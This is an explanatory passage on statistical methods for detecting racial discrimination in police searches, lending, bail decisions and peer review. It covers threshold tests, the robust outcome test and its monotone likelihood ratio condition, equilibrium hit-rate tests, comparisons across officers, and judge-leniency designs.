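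The gap between white and Black drivers ranges from about 4 to 32 points. Much of this variation may be real, because a highway patrol officer looking for drugs and a New York officer looking for weapons make different decisions. But the two North Carolina rows describe the same stops, and changing the definition of a search quadruples the gap. The national study also compared stops in Colorado and Washington before and after marijuana was legalised. The estimated thresholds there lie roughly between 30 and 70 percent. They fell for all groups after legalisation, though not always significantly, and remained lower for minority drivers.

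These results give more support to the claim that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence than to the claim that they require exactly half as much. Even the first claim depends on the form of the model, as Gaebler and Goel object, and all of the checks keep the pattern of race and location terms that the studies share.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the pattern is therefore valuable. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2025) followed 54,170 drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. The same driver was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when recorded as Hispanic, or 24 percent of the average search rate. The estimate changed little after adjusting for officer, place and time.

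This design compares drivers with themselves, so it needs no assumption about how risk differs between white and Hispanic people. But it covers only drivers whose race officers perceived inconsistently, and it offers no evidence about Black drivers. It supports the finding that officers treat Hispanic drivers worse, but can't show whether the reason is a lower threshold or statistical discrimination.

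Recent police audits still use hit rates. Suffolk County Police Department's *2024 Traffic Stop Data Analysis* (2025) examined nearly 160,000 stops in New York State, using a veil-of-darkness test for stops, a hit-rate test for searches and a regression for what happened to drivers afterwards. UConn's *2023-24 MPD Traffic Stop Study* (2026), on police in Washington, D.C., found no statistically significant differences in contraband discovery rates across racial and ethnic groups. In the 2017 national working paper, 28 percent of searches succeeded for both white and Black drivers, but the estimated search thresholds were 20 percent for white drivers and 16 percent for Black drivers. The Washington result could therefore reflect either equal treatment or a double standard.

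## Combining decision rates and success rates in one test

The threshold test estimates the size of a double standard, but it must assume a pattern in how risk varies across races and departments. In March 2025, Gaebler and Goel published a simpler method, the robust outcome test, which uses the same decision and success rates to find only the direction of a double standard. In lending, it indicates discrimination against a group if the bank approves its members less often and its borrowers repay more often. In policing, it indicates discrimination against a group if officers search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. If neither group meets both conditions, the result is inconclusive.

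On the statewide North Carolina figures, the test indicates discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers. It is inconclusive for Asian drivers, because officers searched them less often than white drivers and those searches succeeded less often than searches of white drivers. The comparison of Black and white drivers is inconclusive in the 42 departments, including Raleigh, where the benchmark and outcome tests disagree. The threshold test's conclusions about those departments therefore depend on the pattern it assumes.

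### The theorem

As the red and blue drivers showed, two groups' decision and success rates alone don't reveal which group faces the higher threshold. Gaebler and Goel prove that one condition on the shapes of the risk distributions is enough to settle the direction. Call the groups 0 and 1 and their thresholds $t_0$ and $t_1$. Suppose that the risk distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP), and that each group has some members at every level of risk. If

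$$0 < \Pr(D=1 \mid G=1) < \Pr(D=1 \mid G=0)$$

and

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=1) > \Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=0)$$

then $t_0 < t_1$.

In lending, this means the bank holds group 1 to a higher standard. In policing, officers search group 0 more often and with less success, so group 0 faces the lower threshold and is the group they treat worse.

### The monotone likelihood ratio property

The likelihood ratio at a success probability $r$ is $f_1(r)/f_0(r)$, the density of group 1's risk distribution at $r$ divided by the density of group 0's. The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) holds if this ratio only rises or only falls as $r$ increases.

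The MLRP holds if group 1's share of the applicants with a given chance of repaying only rises, or only falls, as that chance increases. For example, group 1 might make up 20 percent of the applicants with a 30 percent chance of repaying, 40 percent of those with a 60 percent chance and 60 percent of those with a 90 percent chance. If its share then fell to 30 percent among the very safest applicants, the property would fail.

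The ratio of heights and the share of people move together because of Bayes' rule. If $p$ is group 1's share of all applicants, the odds that an applicant with success probability $r$ belongs to group 1 are

$$\frac{\Pr(G=1 \mid R=r)}{\Pr(G=0 \mid R=r)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{f_1(r)}{f_0(r)}$$

The first factor on the right is the same for everyone, so the odds rise or fall exactly when the likelihood ratio does.

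For two beta curves, the ratio is a constant multiplied by

$$r^{\alpha_1-\alpha_0}\,(1-r)^{\beta_1-\beta_0}$$

If group 1 has the larger $\alpha$ and the smaller $\beta$, both factors of the likelihood ratio rise with $r$ and the MLRP holds. If group 1 has the larger value of both, the ratio falls to zero at each end, so group 1 is concentrated in the middle and the MLRP fails. Gaebler and Goel show that two different beta curves satisfy the MLRP exactly when they cross once. The MLRP also holds when the groups have equal total counts $\alpha + \beta$, because the group with the larger $\alpha$ must then have the smaller $\beta$.

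This explains why the benchmark and outcome tests agreed on the right conclusion in one of the red and blue scenarios and on the wrong one in the other. In the first scenario, blue drivers have a slightly larger $\alpha$ than red drivers (10.3 against 10.2) and a smaller $\beta$ (16.2 against 18.8), so the curves cross once and the robust outcome test correctly indicates discrimination against red drivers. In the second, blue drivers have smaller values of both parameters. They are over-represented among both the clearly innocent and the most suspicious, so the curves cross twice and the test wrongly indicates discrimination against red drivers.

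For the discriminant curves of the faster threshold test, the MLRP holds exactly when the two groups have the same distance $\delta$. The groups may carry contraband at different rates, but officers must find it equally hard to tell who is carrying it in each group.

### Why one of the two tests has to be right

Under the MLRP, when two groups face the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate has approval and repayment rates at least as high as the other group's. Suppose that one group's share of applicants rises towards the safe end of the line. That group has the higher base rate, and the bank approves at least as large a share of it because its members tend to be safer. Its approved borrowers also repay at least as often, because the group's share keeps rising above the threshold.

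Gaebler and Goel use these facts to prove the theorem in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. Suppose a bank approves group 1 less often than group 0, and group 1's borrowers repay more often. The proof shows that the bank's threshold must be higher for group 1 than for group 0.

If group 1 has the higher base rate, a common threshold would give it an approval rate at least as high as group 0's, and a lower threshold for group 1 would raise its rate further. The records show a lower approval rate for group 1, so the bank must have set a higher threshold for it. The benchmark test is sufficient to show this. Group 1's high repayment rate doesn't prove it, because safer groups tend to repay more often even under a common threshold.

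If group 1 has the lower base rate, a common threshold would give it a repayment rate no higher than group 0's. Lowering its threshold would let in riskier borrowers and reduce the rate further. The records show a higher repayment rate for group 1, so again its threshold must be higher. In this case the conclusion comes from the outcome test, because the lower base rate could by itself explain the low approval rate.

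The analyst usually doesn't know which group has the higher base rate, and so doesn't know whether to trust the test based on decision rates or the one based on success rates. When both tests indicate discrimination against the same group, the analyst doesn't need to know which base rate is higher.

A more general version of the theorem replaces the exact threshold with the assumption that the share of people a decision maker acts on doesn't fall as risk rises. An officer might search 10 percent of drivers with a 20 percent chance of carrying contraband and 60 percent of those with a 40 percent chance. If the two tests agree, the officer searches one group at least as readily as the other at every level of risk, and more readily at some. The analyst can also replace success with another quantity, such as a lender's expected return on a loan.

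This version needs an extra condition, which Gaebler and Goel describe as similar sensitivity to risk in both groups. Search rates that follow two logistic curves with the same slope would meet this condition. Officers who judged one group carefully and another almost at random might not meet it, so erratic judgement that differs by race could cause errors here, as it could in the threshold test.

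### When one group is easier to judge

Gaebler and Goel give an example in which the test fails. A bank approves every applicant who has at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It approves 50 percent of the red group and 38 percent of the blue group. Among approved borrowers, 62 percent of the red group and 67 percent of the blue group repay. The test therefore indicates that the bank holds blue applicants to a higher standard, although both groups face the same 50 percent cutoff.

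The bank can more easily tell good risks from bad ones in the blue group, so that group's risk distribution is more spread out. As with the blue drivers in the second scenario, this lowers the decision rate and raises the success rate. The proof relies on one group having both the higher decision rate and the higher success rate at the common threshold, but here neither group does.

The test also gives the wrong result in the earlier example from Simoiu and colleagues, where each race has low-risk and high-risk drivers and officers apply one threshold to everyone. If 2 percent of white drivers and 10 percent of Black drivers are high-risk, officers search Black drivers at five times the rate of white drivers, and those searches succeed less often, so the test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers. The MLRP fails because the Black share of drivers rises from about its overall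 level among low-risk drivers to 100 percent among those with a 50 percent chance of carrying contraband, then falls to zero among those with a 75 percent chance.

Smooth curves can also make the test give wrong results at search rates like those in real traffic stops. The next table applies the discriminant formulas to two hypothetical groups of drivers who face the same threshold.

| | Group A | Group B |
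|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5 percent | 2 percent |
| Distance $\delta$ | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Chance that a carrier gives a stronger signal than a non-carrier | 80 percent | 94 percent |
| Threshold | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Search rate | 4.0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Hit rate | 31 percent | 44 percent |

Members of group A are more likely to carry contraband, which raises the group's search rate. But officers are less accurate at judging which of them are carrying it, which lowers the group's hit rate. Because officers search group A more often and with less success, the test falsely indicates discrimination.

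Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that the test may be wrong where one group is substantially easier to judge. They add that such a difference may itself be suspicious, because a decision maker might ignore useful information about a group to disguise discrimination. They cite redlining, in which lenders justified refusing loans to racial minorities by ignoring important signs that individual applicants were creditworthy. A failure of the MLRP is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can also have innocent causes.

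### Checks in lending, bail, policing and law school admissions

To find out whether real risk distributions come close to meeting the condition, Gaebler and Goel estimated each person's risk from records in four fields:

| Decision | Outcome | People whose risk they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an online loan | Repayment | About 130,000 applicants in August 2021 |
| Granting bail | Rearrest within two years | About 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida |
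| Frisking a pedestrian | Finding a weapon | About 1.1 million people stopped in New York in 2011 and 2012 |
| Admitting a law student | Passing the bar exam | About 23,000 students who entered law school in 1991 |

They then divided the people in each field into ten risk bands and calculated each group's share of every band. In comparisons of Black with white people and of Hispanic with white people, the shares generally rose or fell from the lowest band to the highest, with some reversals, so the MLRP held only approximately.

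These checks don't directly measure the relevant distribution, which is the distribution of risk given everything the decision maker knew. The New York estimates use 33 recorded facts, such as the time, the place and the officer's stated reason for the stop. If officers read the body language of white pedestrians more accurately than that of Black pedestrians, the groups' risk distributions could differ in a way these facts don't capture. The outcome data are also incomplete, so Gaebler and Goel trained the New York model on people whom officers had frisked and the lending model on people who had received loans, then applied them to everyone stopped or everyone who applied.

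They next tested whether violations of the size they had seen would lead to wrong results. In each field they treated the estimated risk distributions as the true ones, tried pairs of thresholds for white and minority people across the whole range of risk, and calculated the resulting decision and success rates. The robust outcome test was almost always inconclusive when the thresholds were equal. When it did report discrimination, the direction was nearly always right. The ordinary outcome test often reported discrimination where there was none, or against the group the thresholds favoured.

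The results were similar when gradual thresholds replaced the exact ones. The ordinary test did especially badly when base rates differed greatly and the simulated decision makers responded only weakly to risk. In those cases, it indicated a lower standard for the group with the lower base rate almost regardless of the actual standards. The simulations are good evidence that small departures from the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) do little harm, but they can't show that the departures are small for risk as the decision maker perceives it.

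### Double standards that the test misses

The cost of this reliability is that the test often reaches no conclusion, particularly when base rates are far apart. Consider three hypothetical groups of loan applicants whose risk distributions are simple beta curves. Every pair of them has the MLRP. A common threshold of 50 percent gives these rates:

| Group | Density of the risk distribution | Base rate | Approval rate | Repayment rate |
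|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $2r$ | 67 percent | 75 percent | 78 percent |
| Middle | $1$ | 50 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Risky | $2(1-r)$ | 33 percent | 25 percent | 67 percent |

The safer group in any pair has both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate, so the test is rightly inconclusive. Suppose the bank now raises the threshold for one group and keeps it at 50 percent for the other. Between the safe and middle groups, the test detects discrimination against the middle group once its threshold passes 56 percent, and against the safe group once its threshold passes 71 percent. Between the safe and risky groups, the figures are 67 percent for the risky group and 87 percent for the safe group. So the test would still be inconclusive if the bank required an 85 percent chance of repayment from the safe group and only 50 percent from the risky group.

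Gaebler and Goel found the same pattern in their simulations. Base rates differed most in law school admissions, where the test was inconclusive for a large share of the threshold pairs. They also simulated beta curves with equal total counts and a wide range of base rates, and the test was conclusive less often as the base rates moved apart. An inconclusive result therefore isn't evidence of equal treatment. In the earlier example with 100 applicants in each group, the test would have been inconclusive both before and after the bank began to discriminate.

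The test also doesn't measure how large the discrimination is. The result is the same for thresholds of 10 and 9 percent as for thresholds of 10 and 1 percent, if both pairs produce gaps in the required directions. Gaebler and Goel suspect that larger gaps in the two rates indicate greater discrimination, but estimating its size from those gaps would probably require assumptions about the form of the risk distributions, as the threshold test does.

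### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to searches in the stop records that California requires its police to keep. The 2022 data cover more than 4.5 million stops by 536 agencies. They excluded consensual encounters, stops in schools, and stops of people officers knew were on probation or parole or had a warrant against them. They then kept only agencies with at least 1,000 stops of Black, Hispanic and white people, which left 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies.

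The test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and it was inconclusive in nearly all the other comparisons. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel doubt that result because it conflicts with a large body of earlier research on police discrimination, though, as with Raleigh, the conflict doesn't prove the result wrong.

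The theorem gives a better reason. Gaebler and Goel think that, among people stopped in California, white people probably had the lower base rate. If so, officers who applied one threshold to everyone would tend to have a higher hit rate when they searched Black people. A lower hit rate for Black people, as in the 33 agencies, therefore suggests that officers applied a lower threshold to them.

The data can't show whether the MLRP holds in California, because officers record many details only when they carry out a search, and without those details an analyst can't estimate the risk of people who weren't searched. Gaebler and Goel rely instead on the New York check, which they regard as closely related. But that check concerns pedestrians whom officers might frisk for weapons, while the California records mostly concern vehicle stops and cover all contraband. The New York check therefore makes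 the MLRP plausible in California but doesn't test it there. Gaebler and Goel say that other methods might be more appropriate if an analyst could estimate risk accurately, which risk-adjusted regression requires.

The agency counts also don't account for sampling error, because they depend only on the direction of each agency's two gaps. An agency that searched 100 Black people and found contraband on 25 would have a 25 percent hit rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a small gap could easily be due to chance. Gaebler and Goel describe a significance test that runs a one-sided test on each gap and keeps the larger p-value. An agency then counts as discriminating only if both gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

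When a test pools all of an agency's stops, it can count differences between neighbourhoods as discrimination. If officers apply a lower threshold in neighbourhoods where many minority residents live, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike, the pooled test can find discrimination while a separate test in each neighbourhood would find none. Gaebler and Goel prefer the pooled test in this case because separate tests would hide the larger pattern.

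California Policy Lab's *Racial Disparities in Searches During Police Stops* (2026) covers the state's 4.7 million stops in 2023. Officers searched 19 percent of the Black people and 14 percent of the Hispanic people they stopped, compared with 13 percent of all people stopped. They found contraband or evidence in 30 percent of searches of white people, the highest rate for any group, and in 25 percent of searches of Hispanic people. Native American, Black and Hispanic people had the highest search rates, so applying the test to these statewide figures would indicate discrimination against all three groups relative to white people. The test would be inconclusive for Middle Eastern and South Asian people, who had the lowest search rates and the lowest success rates, as in the RIPA Board's draft figures for 2025.

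Searches connected with an arrest weaken this comparison. They made up 47 percent of all searches, and the records don't show whether officers found contraband because of the arrest or made the arrest because of the contraband. California Policy Lab warns that the discovery rates may be too high for searches made before an arrest. It also reports that Black and Hispanic people were the least likely to be searched because of an arrest, so part of the gap in discovery rates may come from differences in the types of searches each group experienced. Gaebler and Goel don't exclude arrest-related searches from the 2022 data.

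### Borderline papers in peer review

The 2026 study *Bias at the Borderline* adapted the test to decisions at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. When reviewers' scores don't settle whether to accept a paper, an official called an area chair decides. The study covers 10,416 such borderline papers from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with the same scores, area chairs accepted those with no author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often.

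If chairs held these papers to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should have done better afterwards. The study tested this with citations and two kinds of originality measure. It also tracked what happened to rejected papers. Lending and police records don't contain comparable outcomes for people a bank turned away or officers let go. None of the 27 comparisons by institution, country and gender showed both a lower acceptance rate and better later results for the same group. Accepted papers from less prestigious institutions received about 0.07 standard deviations fewer citations.

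Accepted papers from countries outside the Western, rich and democratic group received slightly more citations than other accepted papers, so the ordinary outcome test would have indicated discrimination against their authors. The robust outcome test also compares acceptance rates, and it was inconclusive because chairs accepted these papers slightly more often than others with the same scores.

The study departs from the theorem by adjusting acceptance rates for reviewers' scores, using later results as a stand-in for the quality that chairs were judging, and comparing rejected papers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Citations are a particularly doubtful stand-in, because a famous institution can attract citations to a paper of ordinary quality, which could hide a higher standard for everyone else. To check the MLRP, the study compared the variance of reviewers' scores in the two prestige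 groups and found it almost equal (a ratio of 1.01). That supports the assumption for the scores, but the check doesn't cover what chairs learned from the papers, reviews and replies.

The gap in acceptance rates was 3.4 points among papers whose authors had posted a public version before the decision, and 0.2 points among the others. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers and chairs, but a public version can reveal them. The gap reappeared among submissions for 2026, at 2.8 points, but it is too early to know how those papers will fare.

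*Bias at the Borderline* suggests that chairs may have treated a prestigious institution as a sign of quality. If they gave prestige more weight than it deserved, they held other papers to a higher standard, and those papers' later results should show it. But if they weighed prestige accurately, they applied the same threshold to every paper, and neither the robust outcome test nor the ordinary one would detect the practice, which ICLR tries to prevent by hiding authors' names.

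## Finding borderline cases by comparing decision makers

A group's decision rate and success rate give little information about the people closest to the threshold, so the robust outcome test is often inconclusive. Economists have tried to learn the outcomes of these marginal cases more directly, using methods that need different amounts of data. The least demanding uses only the race of the drivers whom police searched and the result of each search. Another also uses the race of the officer. The most demanding requires cases to be assigned as if at random to lenient and strict decision makers.

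### Drivers who adjust to the chance of a search

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, set out the model mentioned earlier, in which drivers adjust to the risk of a search. Officers sort drivers into types by everything they can see, including race. A driver of some type gains $u$ by carrying drugs undetected and loses $j$ if an officer searches the car. If officers search a share $\gamma$ of that type, carrying drugs is worth $(1-\gamma)u - \gamma j$ on average, which is zero when

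$$\gamma = \frac{u}{u+j}$$

Officers gain from searching a type of driver only if the share of those drivers carrying drugs exceeds their threshold $t$, which is the cost of a search divided by the value of a find.

Suppose the threshold is 30 percent. Drivers of one type gain 10 from carrying drugs if they aren't searched and lose 90 if they are, and drivers of another type gain 20 or lose 80. If 40 percent of the second type carried drugs, officers would search all of them, and they would stop carrying drugs. If only 20 percent did, officers would stop searching them, and all of them would start carrying. Behavior is stable only when exactly 30 percent of each type carry drugs and officers search 10 percent of the first type and 20 percent of the second.

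In this equilibrium, the search rate depends on the drivers' incentives and the hit rate depends on the officers' threshold. If the second type is more common among Black drivers, officers will search Black drivers more often, but searches will succeed 30 percent of the time for both races. A lower hit rate for one race would mean that officers apply a lower threshold to that race. Drivers don't have to randomize, because drivers of the same type may differ slightly in how much they gain from carrying drugs, and those who gain most will carry them.

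The test doesn't require data on drivers whom officers stopped but didn't search, or on what made officers suspicious. If the model is right, hit rates should be equal for men and women, or for any other groups that officers can tell apart and have no preference between.

### Searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland

Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,590 searches that Maryland State Police made on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. The police recorded the searches under the settlement of a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought over racial profiling. About 63 percent of the searched drivers were Black, while a study for the ACLU had put the Black share of drivers on the road at 18 percent.

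Officers found drugs on 34 percent of the Black drivers they searched, 32 percent of the white drivers and 11 percent of the Hispanic drivers. Chance could easily explain the gap between Black and white drivers (p = 0.33), but not the lower rate for Hispanic drivers. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers, and that under their model the low rate for Hispanic drivers implied prejudice against them. Only 97 of the searches were of Hispanic drivers.

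The result also depends on what officers want to find. The test counted any amount of drugs as a success, including a little marijuana. Hispanic drivers carrying drugs seemed to have larger quantities, though there were too few of them to be sure. In the version published in 2001, Knowles and colleagues qualify their finding about Black drivers for the case where police value only large finds.

The settlement covered the whole state police force. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, extended the analysis to the force's other searches and to later years.

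| Maryland State Police searches | White hit rate | Black hit rate | Hispanic hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 95, 1995–1999 | 32.6 percent | 34.9 percent | 12.4 percent |
| All roads, 1995–1999 | 35.2 percent | 29.4 percent | 10.2 percent |
| Interstate 95, 1995–2006 | 27.7 percent | 26.1 percent | 7.7 percent |
| Other roads, 1995–2006 | 40.8 percent | 29.3 percent | 9.5 percent |

Sanga reproduced the original result on Interstate 95, but elsewhere searches of Black drivers were much less successful than searches of white drivers. The lawsuit mainly concerned Interstate 95, so Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behaviour there in response.

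The table also shows that the hit rate for white drivers was 13 points higher on other roads than on Interstate 95. This is a problem for the model, because a single threshold should produce the same hit rate everywhere. Either officers' thresholds varied by place or drivers had not adjusted as the model assumes. If thresholds vary by place, hit rates can differ by race without prejudice, because one race may drive more often where police search readily. Sanga therefore compared drivers searched in the same area, using the 84 percent of searches with a usable location. The gap between Black and white drivers shrank from 9.8 to 7.7 points, so location explained only about a fifth of it.

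### Objections to the equilibrium

*Searching for Equilibrium* (Engel and Tillyer 2008) questions the model's assumptions and also objects that a low hit rate doesn't reveal an officer's motive. An officer who wrongly believes that minority drivers often carry drugs will search many innocent ones, even if the officer doesn't dislike them. In the same journal issue, *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches* (Persico and Todd 2008) defends the model with the Maryland data. But nearly equal hit rates for two races can also arise by coincidence, so they don't show that drivers adjust.

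Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may carry drugs regardless of what police do, because there are too few officers to search everyone they suspect. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, extended the model to cover offenders whom police often fail to observe, which brings back the infra-marginality problem. Suppose that committed dealers, who always have drugs, make up 2 percent of searched white drivers and 10 percent of searched Black drivers. If searches of both races succeed 34 percent of the time, police find drugs on about 33 percent of the other white drivers they search and 27 percent of the other Black drivers. The equal hit rates would hide a lower search threshold for Black drivers.

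Anwar and Fang (2005), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, object that if every type of driver of a given race were equally likely to carry drugs, as the model implies, an officer would learn nothing from the smell of marijuana or a confused account of the journey. Police guidelines assume that such signs are informative. Guilty drivers may behave differently during a stop because they are guilty, and an officer who notices will find some drivers much more suspicious than others.

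There is little direct evidence on whether drivers respond to search rates, and the best of it goes against the model. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied a well-publicised operation in 2014 that moved many Texas state troopers to the border region. Stops and searches there rose sharply, but the hit rate hardly changed. In the model, drivers who face more searches than their equilibrium rate stop carrying drugs, so the hit rate should have fallen. Feigenberg and Miller call their evidence suggestive. They also cite a study of New York, where a policy of searching and frisking more people in particular places had no effect on hit rates.

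Unless people adjust their behavior to the odds of being checked, equal hit rates are no better evidence of equal thresholds than in an ordinary outcome test. The equilibrium test is most plausible when people face the same checks repeatedly and can learn those odds, as with smugglers who regularly pass through one airport.

### Comparing officers of different races

Anwar and Fang drop the assumption that drivers adjust their behavior, and instead compare officers. In their model, each officer has a threshold for searching, which may depend on the officer's race and the driver's race. A group of officers is unprejudiced if it has the same threshold for drivers of every race, even if it searches more readily than officers of another race.

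The earlier hypothetical group has 1,000 drivers, of whom 500 have a 5 percent chance of carrying contraband, 300 have a 20 percent chance and 200 have a 60 percent chance. A second hypothetical group has 700 drivers at 5 percent, 200 at 20 percent and 100 at 40 percent. Eager officers search at a threshold of 10 percent and reluctant officers at 30 percent, and either kind may lower its threshold for the second group.

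| Officers | Threshold for first and second group | First group: search rate, hit rate | Second group: search rate, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager, unbiased | 10 and 10 percent | 50 percent, 36 percent | 30 percent, 27 percent |
| Reluctant, unbiased | 30 and 30 percent | 20 percent, 60 percent | 10 percent, 40 percent |
| Eager, biased | 10 and 4 percent | 50 percent, 36 percent | 100 percent, 11.5 percent |
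| Reluctant, biased | 30 and 10 percent | 20 percent, 60 percent | 30 percent, 27 percent |
| Reluctant, strongly biased | 30 and 4 percent | 20 percent, 60 percent | 100 percent, 11.5 percent |

When both kinds of officer are unbiased, the eager ones search a larger share of drivers in each group and have a lower hit rate in each. If the eager officers are unbiased and the reluctant ones strongly biased, the order of their search rates reverses from one group to the other. Eager officers search 50 percent of the first group and reluctant officers 20 percent, but in the second group eager officers search 30 percent and reluctant officers 100 percent. Such a reversal means that at least one kind of officer has different thresholds for the two groups, but it doesn't identify which.

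The test avoids the infra-marginality problem because it compares different officers' results with the same group of drivers, whose risk distribution is the same for every officer. It never compares one group's hit rate with another's, so the two groups may differ in any way.

### Florida's highway patrol

Anwar and Fang applied the test to 906,339 stops and 8,976 searches that 1,469 Florida troopers made between January 2000 and November 2001. Troopers of different races worked in different places, and so might have met different drivers. About a third of the troopers in the Miami area were Hispanic, for instance, compared with almost none in the Panhandle. Anwar and Fang therefore drew repeated samples in which troopers of each race were equally likely to work from each station, and calculated these rates:

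| | White troopers | Hispanic troopers | Black troopers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rate, white drivers | 0.96 percent | 0.76 percent | 0.27 percent |
| Search rate, Black drivers | 1.74 percent | 1.21 percent | 0.35 percent |
| Search rate, Hispanic drivers | 1.61 percent | 0.99 percent | 0.28 percent |
| Hit rate, white drivers | 24.3 percent | 26.0 percent | 39.4 percent |
| Hit rate, Black drivers | 19.9 percent | 20.8 percent | 26.0 percent |
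| Hit rate, Hispanic drivers | 8.5 percent | 14.3 percent | 21.0 percent |

White troopers searched most often and Black troopers least often, whatever the driver's race. Hit rates were in the opposite order, as the model requires. The data therefore show that troopers of different races had different standards for searching, but not that troopers of any race had different standards for drivers of different races.

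Other tests give a different answer for the same troopers. Across all troopers, hit rates were 25.1 percent for white drivers, 20.9 percent for Black drivers and 11.5 percent for Hispanic drivers, so the test of Knowles and colleagues would indicate prejudice against both minorities. Since troopers also searched both minorities more often, the robust outcome test would give the same result. Mason, an economist at Florida State University, applied another test to data from the same highway patrol and found that every group of officers was biased against Black male drivers and Latino drivers.

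If Mason is right, the test by officer race would probably miss the bias. In the hypothetical example, when both kinds of officer are biased, the eager ones search all of the second group and the reluctant ones search 30 percent of it, so the eager officers still search more drivers in both groups. Bias that officers share moves all their thresholds in the same direction and usually leaves their order unchanged. Anwar and Fang acknowledge that if the order doesn't flip, the chance of detecting prejudice is zero however many stops the data contain.

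The test can miss bias that is confined to one race of officers. White troopers in Florida were more likely than other troopers to search drivers of every group. If prejudice had also led them to lower their threshold for Black drivers, their search rate for those drivers would only have risen further above other troopers' rates, leaving the ranking unchanged. They did search Black drivers 1.8 times as often as white drivers, compared with 1.3 times for Black troopers, but the test doesn't account for the size of such gaps.

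A reversal does appear in Boston data that Anwar and Fang discuss, where Black officers searched white drivers more often than white officers did, and white officers searched Black drivers more often than Black officers did. By their reasoning, at least one group of officers was prejudiced. But they also caution that city residents may share more information with officers of their own race, which weakens that conclusion. On a highway, troopers of every race are more likely to learn the same things about a driver.

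The method requires data on each officer's race, and the groups of officers being compared must meet similar drivers. Anwar and Fang suggest applying it to mortgages by comparing banks in the same city instead of officers of different races. If two banks attracted similar applicants, and one denied a higher share of white applicants while the other denied a higher share of Black applicants, at least one of them would be holding the two races to different standards.

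### Reading the margin from extra approvals

When cases are randomly assigned to decision makers, an analyst can estimate how marginal cases turn out without knowing which cases are marginal. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants from each of two groups to a strict loan examiner and another 1,000 from each group to a lenient one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict examiner: approved | 600 | 400 |
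| Strict examiner: repaid | 564 (94 percent) | 368 (92 percent) |
| Lenient examiner: approved | 700 | 500 |
| Lenient examiner: repaid | 644 (92 percent) | 454 (91 percent) |
| Extra approvals | 100 | 100 |
| Extra repayments | 80 | 86 |

Because the assignment was random, the lenient examiner's applicants were much like the strict examiner's. The extra 100 people approved in each group must therefore be applicants the strict examiner would have rejected. Of these borderline applicants, 80 percent repaid in group A and 86 percent in group B, which suggests that group B faced the stricter standard. An ordinary outcome test would suggest the opposite, because group B's overall repayment rate is lower with both examiners.

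The calculation divides the difference in successes by the difference in approvals:

$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1, D=1 \mid \text{lenient}) - \Pr(Y=1, D=1 \mid \text{strict})}{\Pr(D=1 \mid \text{lenient}) - \Pr(D=1 \mid \text{strict})}$$

Marx graphs successes against searches. The records of a single police force give one point on a curve, which is not enough to find its slope. Two decision makers who judge similar people give two points, and the slope of the line between them is the difference in their successes divided by the difference in their searches.

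The extra applicants lie between the two examiners' thresholds, not at either one, so a smaller infra-marginality problem remains. The lenient examiner could have a threshold of 78 percent for both groups, and the strict one 88 percent, if group A's applicants in that range were mostly near the bottom and group B's near the top. With many examiners whose thresholds are close together, each comparison covers a narrower range and leaves less room for such differences. Canay and colleagues analyse the difficulty of having only a few decision makers.

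The method also assumes that an examiner affects repayment only by approving or rejecting the loan. If lenient examiners also offered lower interest rates, those rates might lead their borrowers to repay more often. The method also requires monotonicity, meaning that examiners rank applicants in the same order, so the lenient one approves everyone whom the strict one would approve. Suppose instead that the lenient examiner approves 150 people whom the strict one would reject, of whom 120 repay, and rejects 50 whom the strict one would approve, of whom 48 would have repaid. The formula gives 72 extra repayments from 100 extra approvals, or 72 percent, although 80 percent of the 150 repaid.

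### Bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) developed this design in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* to test for racial bias in pretrial release. In the United States, a judge usually decides on bail within a day or two of an arrest, in a hearing that lasts a few minutes. The judge is supposed to release most defendants while limiting the risk that they will commit new crimes or miss court dates. Courts assign judges by rota, so judges who differ greatly in leniency see similar defendants.

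A judge biased against Black defendants releases them only at a lower risk of misconduct than white defendants, so the borderline white defendants the judge releases are riskier than the borderline Black defendants.

Arnold and colleagues found that marginally released white defendants were about 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended than marginally released Black defendants. The lower figure is a weighted average across judges, based on the same principle as the formula above. The higher figure comes from estimating the margin for each judge separately and weighting the judges equally, which requires more assumptions. The similarity of the two figures suggests that the result doesn't come from a few heavily weighted judges. Adjusting for racial differences in crime type and prior offences barely changed the result.

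Arnold and colleagues also ran both of the older tests on their data, and neither found any bias. The comparison of average success rates doesn't isolate marginal cases, and it pointed, if anything, towards bias against white defendants. The test by the decision maker's race is weak when decision makers of different races share a bias, and Arnold and colleagues found that white and Black judges alike were biased against Black defendants.

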